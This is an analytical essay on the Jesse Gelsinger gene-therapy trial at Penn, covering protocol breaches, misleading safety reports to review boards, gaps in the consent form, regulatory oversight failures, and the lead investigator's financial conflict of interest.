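The investigators first replied that Gelsinger had been within the limit when he enrolled. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Gene-Therapy Researchers Probe Patient's Death*, they described his ammonia level just before treatment as slightly elevated and said they had expected to manage it with intravenous medicines. The Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab* reported Penn's formal reply in February 2000, which said that an investigator had assessed Gelsinger before the infusion, consulted another who was an expert on OTC deficiency,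 and concluded that the rise was temporary. Penn argued that measurements after the infusion supported that judgement.

The disagreement was partly about when the limit applied. Gelsinger's level the day before treatment was roughly twice his level at enrolment in June, which implies that the June figure was about 45, below even the old limit of 50. But the first two versions of the protocol had required a level below 50 "at the time of the study". From version 2 onwards, the protocol gave a limit of 70 without specifying when it applied. The revision therefore raised the limit and also removed the words that would most clearly have excluded him in September.

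The FDA thought the later protocol was clear enough. A patient's condition can change suddenly in OTC deficiency, so the agency considered the readings closest to the infusion the most relevant. In March 2000 it rejected Penn's explanation and said the researchers should have waited to see whether the level fell, The Daily Pennsylvanian reported.

Wilson gave up much of the defence in 2009, acknowledging that the team had not specified when the ammonia level had to be below 70 and had not allowed for how much ammonia levels fluctuate in people with the disease. He wrote that Gelsinger's readings before and just after the infusion had fluctuated around 70 and that the clinicians had not thought this medically relevant. The two readings the FDA cited were 63% and 30% above the limit, so others must have been lower. The clinicians may have been right about his condition, but, as Wilson conceded,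 the protocol did not let them set the limit aside on those grounds.

Penn also argued that no scientific evidence linked Gelsinger's ammonia level to his death, and that the FDA had never asserted a link. The evidence that the vector provoked a fatal immune reaction supports Penn. But researchers had not settled whether high ammonia could make such a reaction more likely, a possibility that Xandra Breakefield, a RAC member from Massachusetts General Hospital, raised in December 1999. Batshaw answered that the vector had not raised ammonia any further in one study of mice with OTC deficiency, but that result did not show whether high ammonia affected the reaction to the vector. Wilson added that his team was considering repeating its toxicity studies in such mice after giving them extra protein, which would have come closer to an answer.

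The FDA could object to the breach without showing that it had caused the death. That month, an agency official told Seachrist that the FDA was still examining whether human error had contributed, but that protocol violations were very serious in themselves. The entry limit existed because high ammonia is dangerous to people with OTC deficiency, regardless of the vector's effects. If the team had waited for a lower reading, Gelsinger would have received the vector on 13 September only if his level had fallen by then.

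The FDA also found that the Institute had failed to document properly that any of the 18 participants was eligible on admission, and that it had developed its eligibility forms only after Gelsinger's death. Penn replied that it had documented each person's eligibility at enrolment, and that the later forms were checklists for its own review after the death. Even if Penn was right, a record that Gelsinger was eligible in June could not establish that he was still eligible in September.

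### Other entry limits

The protocol also excluded people with too many antibodies against the vector. Laboratories measure these by diluting blood serum until it no longer neutralises the virus. A higher result means more antibodies, and participants needed one below 1,280. The Institute asked the FDA to drop this requirement, and the agency refused by telephone on 23 February 1998. About two weeks later, the team treated someone whose result was exactly 1,280. Wilson later acknowledged that there should have been no confusion about "less than". This limit would not have excluded Gelsinger, whose result was 80.

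In the same call, the FDA told the Institute to wait at least 30 days between infusions, to see whether any anaemia resolved before the next person received the vector. The team discussed the call at a meeting on 25 February, which Wilson attended. On 9 March the team treated a participant 14 days after the previous one. The dates suggest that this was also the person with too many antibodies. If so, the team broke two of the FDA's instructions from that call when it gave this infusion. The FDA made the charge about the interval in 2000 but did not repeat it in 2002.

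The order in which men and women were treated caused another dispute. The FDA had wanted any man to be treated third in his cohort because men with OTC deficiency might be more fragile. Wilson wrote to his team that he would put this in the protocol and consent documents. Gelsinger was the second member of cohort six. Raper told the RAC that the team had obtained permission to treat a man second, starting with cohort five. Eggerman replied that the permission had applied to cohort five, and that nobody had asked about cohort six.

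Penn called Gelsinger's place in the sequence a good-faith reading of the guidelines. None of the three men treated earlier had reacted very differently from the women in their cohorts, and nothing in Gelsinger's medical chart suggested that his sex had contributed to his death. But the earlier men's reactions offered limited reassurance because all three had received lower doses. A written amendment defining the exception for cohort five would have prevented much of the argument. In its March warning letter to Wilson, the FDA accused him of failing to write agreed changes into the protocol (Seachrist, 2000).

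Sometimes the team did not carry out the tests it needed to apply its limits. The protocol required ammonia tests three days and one day before each infusion. One participant was tested only 15 and 13 days before, and another only 19 days before. The team had no baseline blood count for a third participant because someone had not labelled the sample properly. On the day of infusion, this participant's haemoglobin was already low enough to count as Grade II. The FDA thought an earlier test should have led the team to delay. The team went ahead, and the participant developed Grade III anaemia, with abnormalities that continued to day 150.

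The researchers might have learned more about participants' immune systems from another test. The protocol provided for blood samples to measure cytotoxic lymphocytes, white blood cells that kill infected cells. The FDA understood that the team would use the results to assess participants' existing immunity and their eligibility. Wilson replied that the test was optional and that the Institute had lacked the money and staff to perform it. By April 2000, the laboratory had not fully developed the test, and nobody had analysed the samples.

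### Why the researchers were poor judges of their own limits

Wilson attributed many of the breaches to a lack of resources. Each research nurse oversaw as many as three gene-therapy protocols at once. A quality-assurance group of at most seven people was responsible for most compliance work on up to seven experimental products. Wilson accepted that he should not have proceeded without enough staff. He also thought making decisions in team meetings had weakened each person's sense of responsibility.

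More staff would have caught a missing blood test but would not necessarily have resolved the conflict in the investigators' role. To apply section 4.3, the team had to grade a side effect, decide whether it counted, and then interrupt its own work. Waiting would obviously set back a trial that struggled to find eligible volunteers, whereas any harm from the next infusion was uncertain. The clinicians' expertise also gave them good medical reasons to regard a brief enzyme rise or a fluctuating ammonia level as harmless, which made such results easier to explain away.

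A fixed limit is useful because it applies before anyone has worked out what a result means. If investigators may disregard it whenever they think the result unimportant, it adds little to the judgement they would have used anyway. Gelsinger's ammonia level is the clearest example. The doctors decided for themselves whether he was well enough, instead of applying the requirement that his level be below 70.

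The FDA could reach a different answer only if the team contacted it. Siegel told the RAC that investigators usually complete a phase I trial using their own judgement and the protocol's dosing and stopping rules, and need not ask the agency for permission between required reports. The OTC trial had an extra safeguard, a telephone call to the agency before each new dose, but the team had agreed to it only verbally. When the team did not call after cohort four, nothing prevented it from starting cohort five. The Institute made the vector itself, so it did not need an outside supplier to release the next dose.

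Penn acknowledged part of this problem in its reply, saying that standard written procedures would have helped ensure that the Institute obtained a "clear and unambiguous acknowledgement" from the FDA before moving to a new stage. Under such a procedure, the trial would have to wait until the FDA responded. The investigators could still argue that an abnormal result was harmless, but they would have to persuade someone who was not running the trial.

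By March 2000, Penn had also hired an outside company to oversee the Institute's clinical trials. The company would have depended on Penn for its fee, but its staff would have had less at stake in the next infusion than the investigators did. Penn gave up the Institute's trials two months later, so there was little time to see whether the arrangement worked.

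## What the reviewers were told about earlier harm

The IRBs and the FDA could challenge the investigators' decisions only if they knew about the abnormal results behind them. Neither had staff at the bedside, so they relied on the documents the investigators chose to submit. By the summer of 1999, the FDA had figures on the liver injuries in cohort four, but Penn's IRB had received reassuring summaries, and Gelsinger and his father had heard mainly about flu-like symptoms.

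### Annual reports to the IRBs

Each August, Wilson sent Penn's IRB a progress report and asked it to renew its approval. In its 2002 letter to him, the FDA compared the three reports with the laboratory record.

| Report to Penn's IRB | What Wilson reported | Laboratory record, according to the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August 1997, on the first three participants | "0" people with adverse effects | Grade I and II reactions in all three |
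| 14 August 1998, on the first ten participants | No "significant" toxicities; liver enzyme rises below 1.5 times the upper limit of normal within six days | Four people above 1.5 times, one of them at 7.9 times |
| 9 August 1999, the last before Gelsinger's death | No significant toxicities; everyone had "remained well" | Grade III toxicities among the six people treated since the previous report |

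The 1997 report contradicted itself. Wilson entered "0" on the form, but in the cover letter he described mild anaemia in the first participant. He blamed the amount of blood the team had drawn for tests and wrote that the next two participants had avoided anaemia because the team had roughly halved that amount. But according to the FDA, two more participants had developed Grade I (mild) anaemia. If it appeared even when the team drew less blood, the vector became a more plausible cause.

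In June 1998, Wilson also wrote to the IRB at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia that there had been no significant toxicities. The first Grade III enzyme rise had occurred four days earlier, so the result may not yet have reached him. But he repeated the statement to Penn's IRB in August, seven weeks later.

The August letter reported raised enzymes in 55.5% of participants. That figure matches five people out of nine but no whole number out of ten, so the calculation may have left out the tenth participant, who had the worst result. Even without that person, the letter's claim that all the rises had stayed below 1.5 times the limit was wrong, because three others had exceeded that level. Another reading, 3.7 times the limit, came on day 8, outside the six days the letter covered.

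Wilson attached a table of adverse events, but it covered only the first 48 hours after each infusion, which was too short to show the full effect on the liver. The table listed a Grade II enzyme rise for one participant, who had reached Grade III by day 4. Another entry listed a haemoglobin result as pending, although the laboratory had already found anaemia and the participant had left hospital. Even so, a Grade II rise was incompatible with the figure of 1.5 in the letter, and a board member who compared the two documents could have asked for an explanation.

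The last report was dated five weeks before Gelsinger's infusion. Wilson later said he had corrected the earlier errors in the 1998 and 1999 reports. But the 1999 table listed a Grade III enzyme rise and a Grade III fever as Grade II, and omitted one participant's anaemia and a fall in platelets. The cover letter still described a trial without significant toxicity.

Wilson also wrote in 1999 that there had been no "serious" adverse effects. That was easier to defend, since a brief Grade III enzyme rise need not be serious in the regulatory sense. But the protocol used "significant" for Grades III and IV, so the statement using that word was wrong by the team's own definition.

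The FDA thought a correction a year later was of little use. During that year, Penn's IRB had to decide whether the team should keep raising the dose and whether the trial needed more frequent review. Also, no one told the two IRBs that the FDA had required an extra participant in cohort four after a Grade III case. The news would have alerted them to the FDA's safety concern.

The IRBs could have asked for more information. In January 2000, a federal office that oversaw research on people began investigating a citizen's complaint about how Penn's IRB had reviewed the trial (Rodin, 2000, *President Judith Rodin's Letter to U.S. Senate on Gene Therapy*). Raub (2000), in *Statement by William F. Raub, Ph.D*, told senators that many IRBs were overworked and that few had the authority and resources they needed. A board with nearly a thousand active studies was likely to rely on cover letters.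 To find the enzyme level of 7.9 times the limit, it would have needed the right to see the original records and someone with time to read them.

### The monkeys and the consent form

On 27 October 1998, researchers gave the trial's vector to monkey AH4T. Within two days it showed signs of disseminated intravascular coagulation (DIC), a disorder in which blood clots form throughout the body and use up the clotting factors. Two other monkeys received related vectors and developed such severe DIC that researchers put them down within five days. The OTC team infused its next participant on 17 November and another about four months later, but never added DIC to the consent form.

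Penn told the FDA in February 2000 that the monkey study had no significant implications for the OTC trial, according to a summary in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac. The researchers had done the study for an unrelated colorectal cancer trial. The two monkeys that died had received a different gene, and the third, which received the same generation of vector as the OTC participants, became only mildly ill. All three had received about 17 times the highest dose in the OTC trial.

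Penn's argument about the dose is a good one, because toxicologists deliberately give animals more than people will receive, and a consent form that listed every injury seen at extreme doses would be hard to use. But other evidence weakens Penn's case. According to NIH minutes, Wilson told the RAC in December 1999 that his team had learned from animal studies to watch closely for liver damage and any sign of DIC, and had based its monitoring of patients on those results. A risk that the team considered relevant enough to monitor was also relevant to someone deciding whether to volunteer. Wilson acknowledged in March 2001 that the form should have included DIC.

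A sponsor must report to the FDA within 15 days any animal finding that suggests a significant risk to people, but the sponsor is the first to judge whether a risk is significant. Pilaro, the FDA's reviewer of animal studies, said that after Gelsinger's death the agency had asked for any further toxicity data. The investigators then supplied results from three rhesus monkeys, apparently the same ones. All three had shown evidence of DIC, which was resolving in the survivor. If the FDA had not seen these results before, it had been unable to judge them for itself because Penn considered them irrelevant.

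The FDA also found faults in the Institute's animal research that would have been hard to spot from a finished report. In July 2000, it alleged that the Institute had tested toxicity in monkeys with expired virus that was more than two years old. Weakened virus could make a dose look safer than it was. The agency also thought the pathology report understated liver damage in two monkeys. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *IHGT Gets Another Warning from FDA* reported these charges and that raw study data had been found on open shelves in an unused restroom. The Institute said it had greatly improved its toxicology work since 1998, but Penn did not release its full response.

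Eggerman, the FDA medical officer, told the RAC that the earlier version of the consent form his agency reviewed disclosed that some primates had died after high doses. Paul Gelsinger testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on gene-therapy oversight on 2 February 2000 that Penn had removed the references to monkey deaths from the information it gave him and Jesse (U.S. Senate, *Gene therapy*, 2000). The FDA did not include this removal in its 2002 charges. If Paul's account is right, anyone who checked only the agency's file would have thought that participants knew about the deaths.

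The form also lacked information about harm to people. The FDA found that the team did not update it after the Grade III liver injuries, even though Wilson had decided in January 1999 to exclude people whose medical histories might put them at greater risk. Most participants had significant periods of chills, nausea and vomiting, but the form did not prepare later volunteers for them. Wilson also accepted these criticisms. Peter Cohen, a physician and lawyer who examined parts of the form, told the RAC that a lay reader could reasonably infer that the study had produced no evidence of liver disease.

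### What Gelsinger and his father heard

Penn maintained that every participant had given informed consent, and Paul Gelsinger's account partly supports this. In *A comment from Paul Gelsinger on gene therapy and informed consent*, he recalled that an investigator had explained the risks of an immune response, serious liver damage and complications from the liver biopsy. But when Paul asked about ill effects seen so far, the investigator mentioned only flu-like symptoms and added that the liver can regenerate.

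About a month later, another researcher telephoned and, according to Paul, said that the most recent patient had become 50% better at getting rid of ammonia after the infusion. "We totally dropped our guard," Paul wrote. At the RAC meeting in December 1999, Paul learned that the treatment had not worked in her. The researcher may have believed what he said, since the team had measured partial corrections in a few participants, but the results did not support Paul's conclusion from the call.

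Paul wrote his comment more than eight years after these conversations, and after suing the researchers, but in 2000 he had given senators much the same account of the supposed improvement. A more complete consent form would have helped the family, though they would still have weighed it against encouraging news from an expert on Jesse's disease. California Healthline's *Gene Therapy* reported that Paul urged the government to require an independent patients' advocate at every session where researchers explain the risks. An advocate could have asked what evidence supported the 50% figure, but would have needed access to the trial's results to check the answer.

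### What the FDA knew

In its reply, Penn pointed out that the FDA had received reports on the liver injuries in January 1999 and had still approved the final cohort that August.

The FDA had been involved since the first Grade III case in June 1998. It let the team continue but required an extra participant in cohort four. This would provide more evidence before anyone received a higher dose, but it exposed another person to a dose that had just caused a Grade III injury. The agency also worked with the team on extra tests to find out why platelets were falling at higher doses.

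The data that Penn admitted sending late were due in October and November 1998. They almost certainly concerned participants 013 and 014, since Eggerman said the summaries for the third and fourth members of cohort four arrived about two months after their treatment. By then, it was too late for the FDA to object to participant 014's infusion.

The FDA still had time to object to cohort five. The infusion on 17 November 1998 was probably participant 014's, and the one about four months later was probably the first in cohort five. If so, the FDA had the data for roughly two months before the team raised the dose. The team did not call the FDA before going ahead, but neither Eggerman's account nor Penn's mentions the FDA trying to bring up the results itself.

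By August, the FDA had known the cohort four results for about seven months. It discussed cohort five with the sponsor, then approved a dose ten times the one that had caused Grade III toxicity in at least three members of cohort four. The agency may have considered brief enzyme rises an acceptable risk, especially since the participants had recovered. That would be a defensible medical judgement, but it would also make the FDA partly responsible for the decision to continue.

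In December 1999, FDA officials held the investigators responsible. Kathryn Zoon, who directed the FDA centre that regulated gene therapy, said they should have stopped before treating Jesse Gelsinger or explained to the agency why it was safe to continue. PBS News Hour's *Questions and Answers with Dr. Kathy Zoon* (1999) does not mention the January reports. Paul Gelsinger later blamed both the investigators and the FDA. He wrote that each of the toxicities at a tenth of Jesse's dose should have stopped the trial, and that the FDA had known about them.

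Zoon's criticism applies to the treatment of participant 014, which the team did not discuss with the FDA in advance. It applies less well to the approval of cohort six, because by then the agency had the results and could have ordered a clinical hold. In 2002 the FDA narrowed its charge, so Wilson had to answer mainly for decisions he had not consulted the agency about.

### Staff shortages and written reports

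At the Senate hearing, FDA officials said they had failed to uncover the protocol violations earlier because they were short of staff. According to California Healthline, the shortages forced them to rely on scientists' written reports instead of inspecting trials on site.

The FDA's reviewers had a heavy workload. Karen Weiss, an FDA official, had told the RAC that about 30 medical officers reviewed reports of serious harm and that each was responsible for around 100 experimental products. Her colleague Noguchi said gene therapy alone produced 20 to 30 such reports a week. By May 2000, an NIH working group had counted 206 active gene-therapy applications at the FDA, which together generated more than 900 protocol changes a year.

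The FDA could probably have discovered some of the problems only through an inspection. An inspector who compared laboratory results with the IRB reports could have found that the boards had received the wrong grades. The inspector could also have found the version of the stopping rule that Wilson never sent to the agency. The FDA found these discrepancies once it investigated.

The shortage of inspectors is a weaker explanation for what happened to the January reports. The FDA already had the reports and knew that nobody had consulted it between participants 013 and 014. A reviewer could have noticed this without a site visit and telephoned Penn. Overwork might explain why nobody did, but more site visits would not have guaranteed that someone acted on the reports.

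### The reports that did not reach the NIH

NIH guidelines required gene-therapy researchers to report every serious adverse event to the agency immediately. After Gelsinger's death, the NIH asked investigators using adenovirus vectors for their safety data. They disclosed 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had previously reported to the NIH. Senator Bill Frist, who chaired the hearing, called the 652 unreported events "really inexcusable".

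In March 2000, the NIH raised the total for adenovirus trials to 970, according to California Healthline's *Human Trials*. The NIH also disclosed 100 serious adverse events in other gene-therapy experiments.

The NIH counted serious harm during a trial whether or not the treatment had caused it, and many participants were already gravely ill, so these figures do not mean that gene therapy had injured hundreds of people. In *Statement of Amy Patterson, M.D* (2000), Patterson testified for the NIH that most of the events reflected the patients' underlying diseases, other drugs such as chemotherapy, or known effects of the vectors such as fever. The NIH still needed the reports to check that explanation and to look for patterns across trials.

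LeRoy Walters, the former RAC chairman, told senators that researchers neglected to report because they stopped taking the committee seriously after it lost its power to approve trials. Patterson replied in effect that this was no excuse, because the duty to report had never depended on that power. It had applied since gene-therapy trials began, and the NIH sent a reminder to every investigator who registered one. Both could be right, since researchers may neglect an unchanged legal duty if they no longer expect consequences.

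Later evidence gives Walters some support. In May 2000, Raub reported that a joint analysis by the FDA and the NIH had found that researchers had sent the FDA the reports it required on time. They had neglected the NIH, which, unlike the FDA, could not stop their trials. Confusion may also have contributed, because the FDA required rapid reports only of harm that was serious, unexpected and associated with the treatment, whereas the NIH wanted reports of every serious event. The NIH could have withdrawn research funds, even from a whole institution, but that was a drastic penalty for failing to file a report.

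Better compliance with the NIH's rule would probably not have brought the OTC trial's liver injuries to the RAC. The enzyme rises were severe but brief, so they probably did not count as "serious", and a national system that collected only serious events could have missed them even with full compliance.

### Why the FDA could not publish what it held

The FDA's files therefore held most of the information missing from the NIH's. But the law required the FDA to keep the contents of drug applications confidential. The agency could discuss an adverse event if the sponsor agreed or had already made it public. Otherwise, it could do so only if its commissioner decided that public health required disclosure. Noguchi told the RAC that the rules protected patients' identities, financial information and trade secrets, and that companies could also claim confidentiality for details such as how they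 made a concentrated vector.

The NIH could publicly discuss only the safety reports it received directly from researchers. Reports the FDA passed on remained confidential. Some sponsors had also begun marking their reports to the NIH as confidential, and several of these arrived in July and August 1999. At its meeting on 2 and 3 September, which ended ten days before Gelsinger received the vector, the RAC declared that researchers should not label adverse event reports confidential.

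Paul Gelsinger told the Senate that a pharmaceutical company had obtained adverse results in similar experiments, and that he and Jesse would have understood the real risks if they had known about those results. He did not name the company in his opening statement. Confidentiality could affect consent because even a candid investigator could tell volunteers only what other research groups had disclosed.

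The FDA could warn other sponsors privately. After Gelsinger's death, it identified twelve applications that involved putting adenovirus into the bloodstream or directly into the liver, and telephoned their sponsors. None reported a similar reaction. The FDA told them to revise their consent forms and agreed with them on protocol changes that kept the total dose at or below 2 × 10¹² particles, about a twentieth of what Gelsinger had received. Weiss said sponsors had never objected to such exchanges of information.

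This worked after the FDA had recognised a danger. Before that, other researchers could not search its files for early signs of harm, such as falling platelets or raised liver enzymes. Most gene-therapy trials were small, and many enrolled people who were already very ill, so one team could easily mistake an effect of the vector for a symptom of the disease. Comparing many trials would make this mistake less likely. The NIH working group concluded that nobody was systematically analysing adverse events across the field and making the results public.

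The RAC's symposium in December 1999 showed some of what researchers could learn from one another. Robert Warren of the University of California, San Francisco, described a cancer patient whose heart lost much of its pumping capacity within minutes of an adenovirus injection. Beaudet, the Baylor specialist, reported severe immediate reactions in newborn calves, some of which died. Neither case matched Gelsinger's illness, and Warren had given adenovirus to 25 patients without seeing lung damage like Gelsinger's. Still, a team about to infuse a high dose would have had good reason to want to know about both cases.

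Companies and patient groups worried about publishing raw reports. Michael Coyne of the National Hemophilia Foundation complained that the media described deaths from patients' underlying diseases as gene-therapy deaths. Robert Spiegel of the drug company Schering-Plough wanted the FDA and the RAC to review reports before releasing them, to avoid alarming the public unnecessarily. At the Senate hearing, Eric Kast, who had cystic fibrosis, feared that if research slowed too much, a cure would come too late for him.

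Most of the working group agreed that experts should analyse the data before presenting them publicly, although a few members wanted the NIH to release reports immediately with identifying details removed. The group recommended a standing panel to look for trends and report on them every year. From December 1999, the FDA sent the NIH weekly notice of the adverse events and protocol changes it received. The NIH could then see which reports it was missing, but it still had to get the details of an event from the investigator before publishing them.

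## The financial stakes of the investigator and the university

James Wilson signed the reassuring reports to Penn's IRB while he owned part of a company that stood to gain if gene therapy worked. His stake was large, and Penn had known about it since 1994. It is much harder to show that the stake changed any decision in the trial, although many people concluded after Gelsinger's death that money explained the failures.

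### Genovo and its value

Wilson and a colleague, Mariann Grossman, founded Genovo in 1992, while Wilson was at the University of Michigan. At first it was mainly a legal entity that owned some of his inventions. In 1995 the biotechnology company Biogen agreed to invest $35 million in it over five years. Craig reported in *Biogen Jumps Into Gene Therapy* that Biogen received a minority stake, rights to Genovo's treatments for cystic fibrosis and an inherited cholesterol disorder, and rights to 20 further gene-therapy drugs. Genovo obtained rights to patented discoveries from Wilson's Institute, and in return Penn was to receive research funding, royalties and a small shareholding. Grossman was then Genovo's only full-time employee and had not yet found laboratories for it, so Biogen was investing largely in the work of Wilson's group at Penn.

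By 1999, Genovo was paying the Institute more than $4 million a year, according to Steinbrook. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Traber out u seeking successor* (2000) put Genovo's contribution at 20% of the Institute's funding. Wilson and his immediate family held 30% of Genovo in non-voting stock, and Penn held 3.2%. Past and present employees of the university and the Institute also owned shares.

Estimates of the value of James Wilson's stake differ by more than a factor of two. The higher estimate, $28.5 million to $33 million, comes from internal Penn papers that the legal scholar Robin Fretwell Wilson (2010) analysed in *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger*. They include a December 1994 memo in which the head of Penn's Center for Technology Transfer gave the number of shares James Wilson would hold and the terms on which Biogen was buying its stake. Biogen was also acquiring rights to products,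 so the price it paid may overstate the value of the shares alone.

The lower estimate dates from August 2000, when Targeted Genetics, a Seattle company, agreed to buy Genovo for 6.63 million of its own shares. Seachrist reported that these were worth $67 million at the time. The *Wall Street Journal* valued Wilson's portion at $13.5 million, and Penn was to receive about $1.4 million. The sale went through that September, the same month Gelsinger's family sued. By then a higher share price had raised the total to $84.5 million, according to BioCentury's *Targeted Genetics completes Genovo acquisition* (2000), but the price later fell sharply. Wilson said that he had not made nearly as much as $13.5 million and that he had played no part in the decision to merge. Steinbrook thought Wilson might have received considerably less than that amount.

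The amount he could have hoped to make is a better guide to his motives during the trial than his eventual proceeds, which he could not have known then. Penn's own papers suggested that amount was tens of millions of dollars.

### What Penn asked and required in 1995

The Center for Technology Transfer asked Penn's Conflict of Interest Standing Committee to review Wilson's involvement with Genovo. According to minutes of its meeting on 6 February 1995, which Steinbrook quotes, members worried that Wilson's several roles would interfere with his duties at Penn and with how the medical school allocated its resources. They asked how he could assure the university that he would be free of conflict when his decisions might affect Genovo, Biogen or his own inventions.

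The draft minutes also record someone asking how Wilson and Penn could avoid liability for damages if a patient died from a product they had made or studied. The question does not appear in the final version. It concerned lawsuits more than safety, but it shows that the possibility of a death had come up more than four years before Gelsinger died.

The discussion continued into the summer, with written comments from a university lawyer, a law professor and members of the committee. Fretwell Wilson reports that several people at Penn warned about the size of the stake. Faculty suggested precautions, including keeping James Wilson out of crucial decisions in the trial.

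On 29 June 1995, Barry Cooperman, Penn's vice provost for research, sent Wilson a letter with the university's terms. By Wilson's account, his stake in Genovo had to stay below 30% and carry no voting rights. He could not take a formal job with the company or join its scientific advisory board, and he gave up the royalties that Penn would normally have passed on to him as an inventor. Two committees would oversee his relationship with Genovo, and the Institute had to tell trial participants about the conflict in writing. Two other provisions repeated the existing policy that Penn's committees must approve research on people and animals.

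Wilson later called the restrictions aggressive by the standards of the time. But they limited his control over Genovo more than his financial interest in its success, since non-voting shares gain as much value as voting ones. He could still chair his department, run the Institute and act as the legal sponsor of its trials. Genovo could still fund his research, and the committee's report specified that the money was for his laboratory alone. None of the known terms assigned anyone outside the team to compare the trial's laboratory results with its safety reports.

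Penn also had its own reasons to let the arrangement continue. According to Steinbrook, the university was aggressively trying to profit from its professors' discoveries. The managing director of its technology-transfer center told the *Philadelphia Inquirer* that "we're looking for some home runs". The center had brought Wilson's case to the committee and supplied the figures on his shares. William Kelley, who had recruited Wilson and ran the health system, had patent interests related to gene transfer.

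Paul Gelsinger later wrote that the committee had "basically ignored" the conflicts, and that this had blinded everyone to the dangers they were seeing. The minutes show, however, that members identified the central problem and debated it for months. But they could only make recommendations, and the university that made the decision also had a share in Genovo.

### The sentence in the consent form

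Participants learned about these interests from a single sentence on page 11 of the consent form, just above the space for their signature. It disclosed that Penn, Wilson and Genovo had "a financial interest in a successful outcome" and that Wilson held an interest in Genovo. Steinbrook notes that such a statement was highly unusual at the time.

The form did not explain what the interests were or how much they might be worth, so a volunteer could not tell whether Wilson owned a few hundred dollars in shares or nearly a third of the company. The sentence also did not mention that Genovo was paying the Institute millions of dollars a year.

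The disclosure still revealed more than Wilson first told the press. In *How We Uncovered the Hidden Fatality in a Clinical Trial*, Nelson and Weiss (2000), the *Washington Post* reporters who covered the case, recalled that he had told Weiss twice in one day that his company, Genovo, had no interest in the OTC experiment. They later found a similar disclosure in an addendum to the protocol, which a small medical journal had reprinted just after Gelsinger's death. Genovo's chief executive then acknowledged that the company had a financial interest in the virus, though not directly in OTC deficiency. Wilson told Weiss there must have been a miscommunication.

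His first answer was true in a narrow sense, because OTC deficiency was too rare to attract much investment and was not one of Genovo's first targets. But Wilson considered it the perfect disease for testing a way to deliver genes to the liver, and Genovo had raised tens of millions of dollars from companies interested in delivery to the liver and lungs.

The family's lawsuit alleged that Penn and several physicians had substantial financial interests in the vectors, and that nobody told Gelsinger how large these interests were. *Legal liabilities in research* explains that a court might have had to decide when an undisclosed conflict makes someone liable and whether people in authority who know about it must intervene. The parties settled, so no court ruled on either question.

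Fuller disclosure might not have changed Gelsinger's decision. Fretwell Wilson cites a survey by Hampson and colleagues in which fewer than 15% of patients in cancer trials said that knowing about a financial tie would have kept them from taking part. But she points out that people who need an experimental treatment may judge such risks differently from someone as healthy as Gelsinger. He could expect no medical benefit from the trial, so he would have given up less by refusing. She also cites research which found that potential participants were more troubled by researchers owning shares than by other financial ties, such as payments for each person enrolled. A sentence that mentioned only "an interest" would not have told them whether the researchers owned shares.

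### Money, prestige and ambition

After the death, Wilson said that the alleged lure of financial gain "played no role in any clinical decisions". He argued that the team had planned the trial and applied for its NIH grant before Genovo received funding, that Genovo did not sponsor the trial or pay for it directly, and that there was little commercial interest in such a rare disease. Steinbrook, however, lists Genovo and the NIH as the main funders of the research and of Wilson's laboratory. Even if no Genovo money went to the hospital, the company was supporting the scientist whose laboratory had developed the vector and who took part in the animal studies.

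By 2009, Wilson had decided that his first response was too simple and that the concerns were legitimate. He wrote that a success in OTC deficiency could have encouraged investors to back gene therapy in general and so made Genovo more valuable. He also thought it was virtually impossible to rule out bias in his own decisions. This leaves open whether the shares actually influenced him.

Wilson's shares in Genovo could have made him more willing to explain away minor warnings, as could ambition or sincere belief in the treatment. But the shares did not give him a simple reason to be reckless, since a participant's death could damage the company as well as the trial.

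Wilson emphasised professional recognition. He wrote that academic medicine measures success mainly by what colleagues think of a scientist's research, and that recognition brings grants and promotion. He acknowledged that pursuing recognition influences researchers' priorities and decisions, and he found this motive hard to separate from the hope of financial gain. He also thought that scientists who believe strongly in their own technology may struggle to describe its limits objectively to volunteers.

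The outside panel appointed by Penn's president observed in its report, published in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac, that creating an institute for gene therapy in itself put pressure on its staff to do clinical research. The panel asked whether it made sense to devote an entire institute to a treatment that researchers had yet to show was effective in people. Staff who had come to Penn to develop gene therapy had a reason to keep its trials going whether or not they owned shares.

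Conflict-of-interest rules mostly do not cover nonfinancial motives. *Is it Really All about the Money* (2021) notes that the revised federal rules for medical research cover only financial ties, although several commentators had urged the government to include other interests. Focusing on money is practical because a university can order a researcher to sell shares but cannot remove his desire for a famous result.

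Other evidence suggests that money was not the whole explanation. Researchers using adenovirus vectors had failed to report hundreds of serious adverse events to the NIH, and they probably did not all have stakes like Wilson's. Wilson said the clinicians had decided to accept Gelsinger's fluctuating ammonia levels, and he attributed many of the OTC trial's other breaches to a lack of staff.

According to Zimmer (2013), Wilson was not allowed any contact with participants because of his conflict of interest over Genovo, and he followed Gelsinger's decline by telephone. Wilson explained the restriction by saying that he had discovered some of the technology and was therefore invested in its success. Raper took the lead in explaining the trial to volunteers and obtaining their consent.

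Separating Wilson from patients may have protected volunteers from an inventor's enthusiasm. But dealing with patients was the smallest part of his role. He still attended team meetings about prospective participants and changes to the protocol, as the FDA pointed out in 2002, and he remained in charge of the reports that the FDA and Penn's IRB depended on.

### Monitoring instead of tighter limits

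Fretwell Wilson examined the conflict in more detail than anyone else who has published on the case. She obtained her documents from Paul Gelsinger and the family's lawyer, who had received them from a whistleblower at Penn. The researchers declined to be interviewed, although James Wilson provided some information through his lawyer. In an earlier chapter, *Estate of Gelsinger v. Trustees of University of Pennsylvania* (2009), she noted that no public court record of the clinical trial's mistakes exists. Her sources therefore show much of what Penn knew about the shares in 1995, but much less about why the researchers acted as they did.

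She concludes that stricter limits on ownership would not have mattered. Even if Penn had made Wilson sell his shares, or had arranged the research funding directly with Biogen, the decisions in the trial might have been the same. She proposes instead that a large financial stake trigger compulsory monitoring, in which university staff check a running trial against its approved plan. Some leading universities already did this for randomly chosen studies. If Penn had monitored the OTC trial, she argues, its staff would probably have discovered the departures from the protocol long before Gelsinger received the vector.

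One of Fretwell Wilson's best examples is the removal of any mention of the animal deaths from the consent form. In her view, the IRB had done its job by reviewing the disclosure and telling the researchers not to change it without permission, but had then trusted them to comply. A monitor could have found the change by comparing two documents, without knowing why anyone had made it.

Her case for monitoring is stronger than her case against limits on ownership. As she acknowledges, Wilson's conflict of interest and participation in the trial do not establish whether different rules would have changed its course. A strict rule might have made him choose between his shares and his position as sponsor. If he had kept the shares, someone else would have had to write the safety reports. That person might have made the same mistakes but would have had no stake in Genovo.

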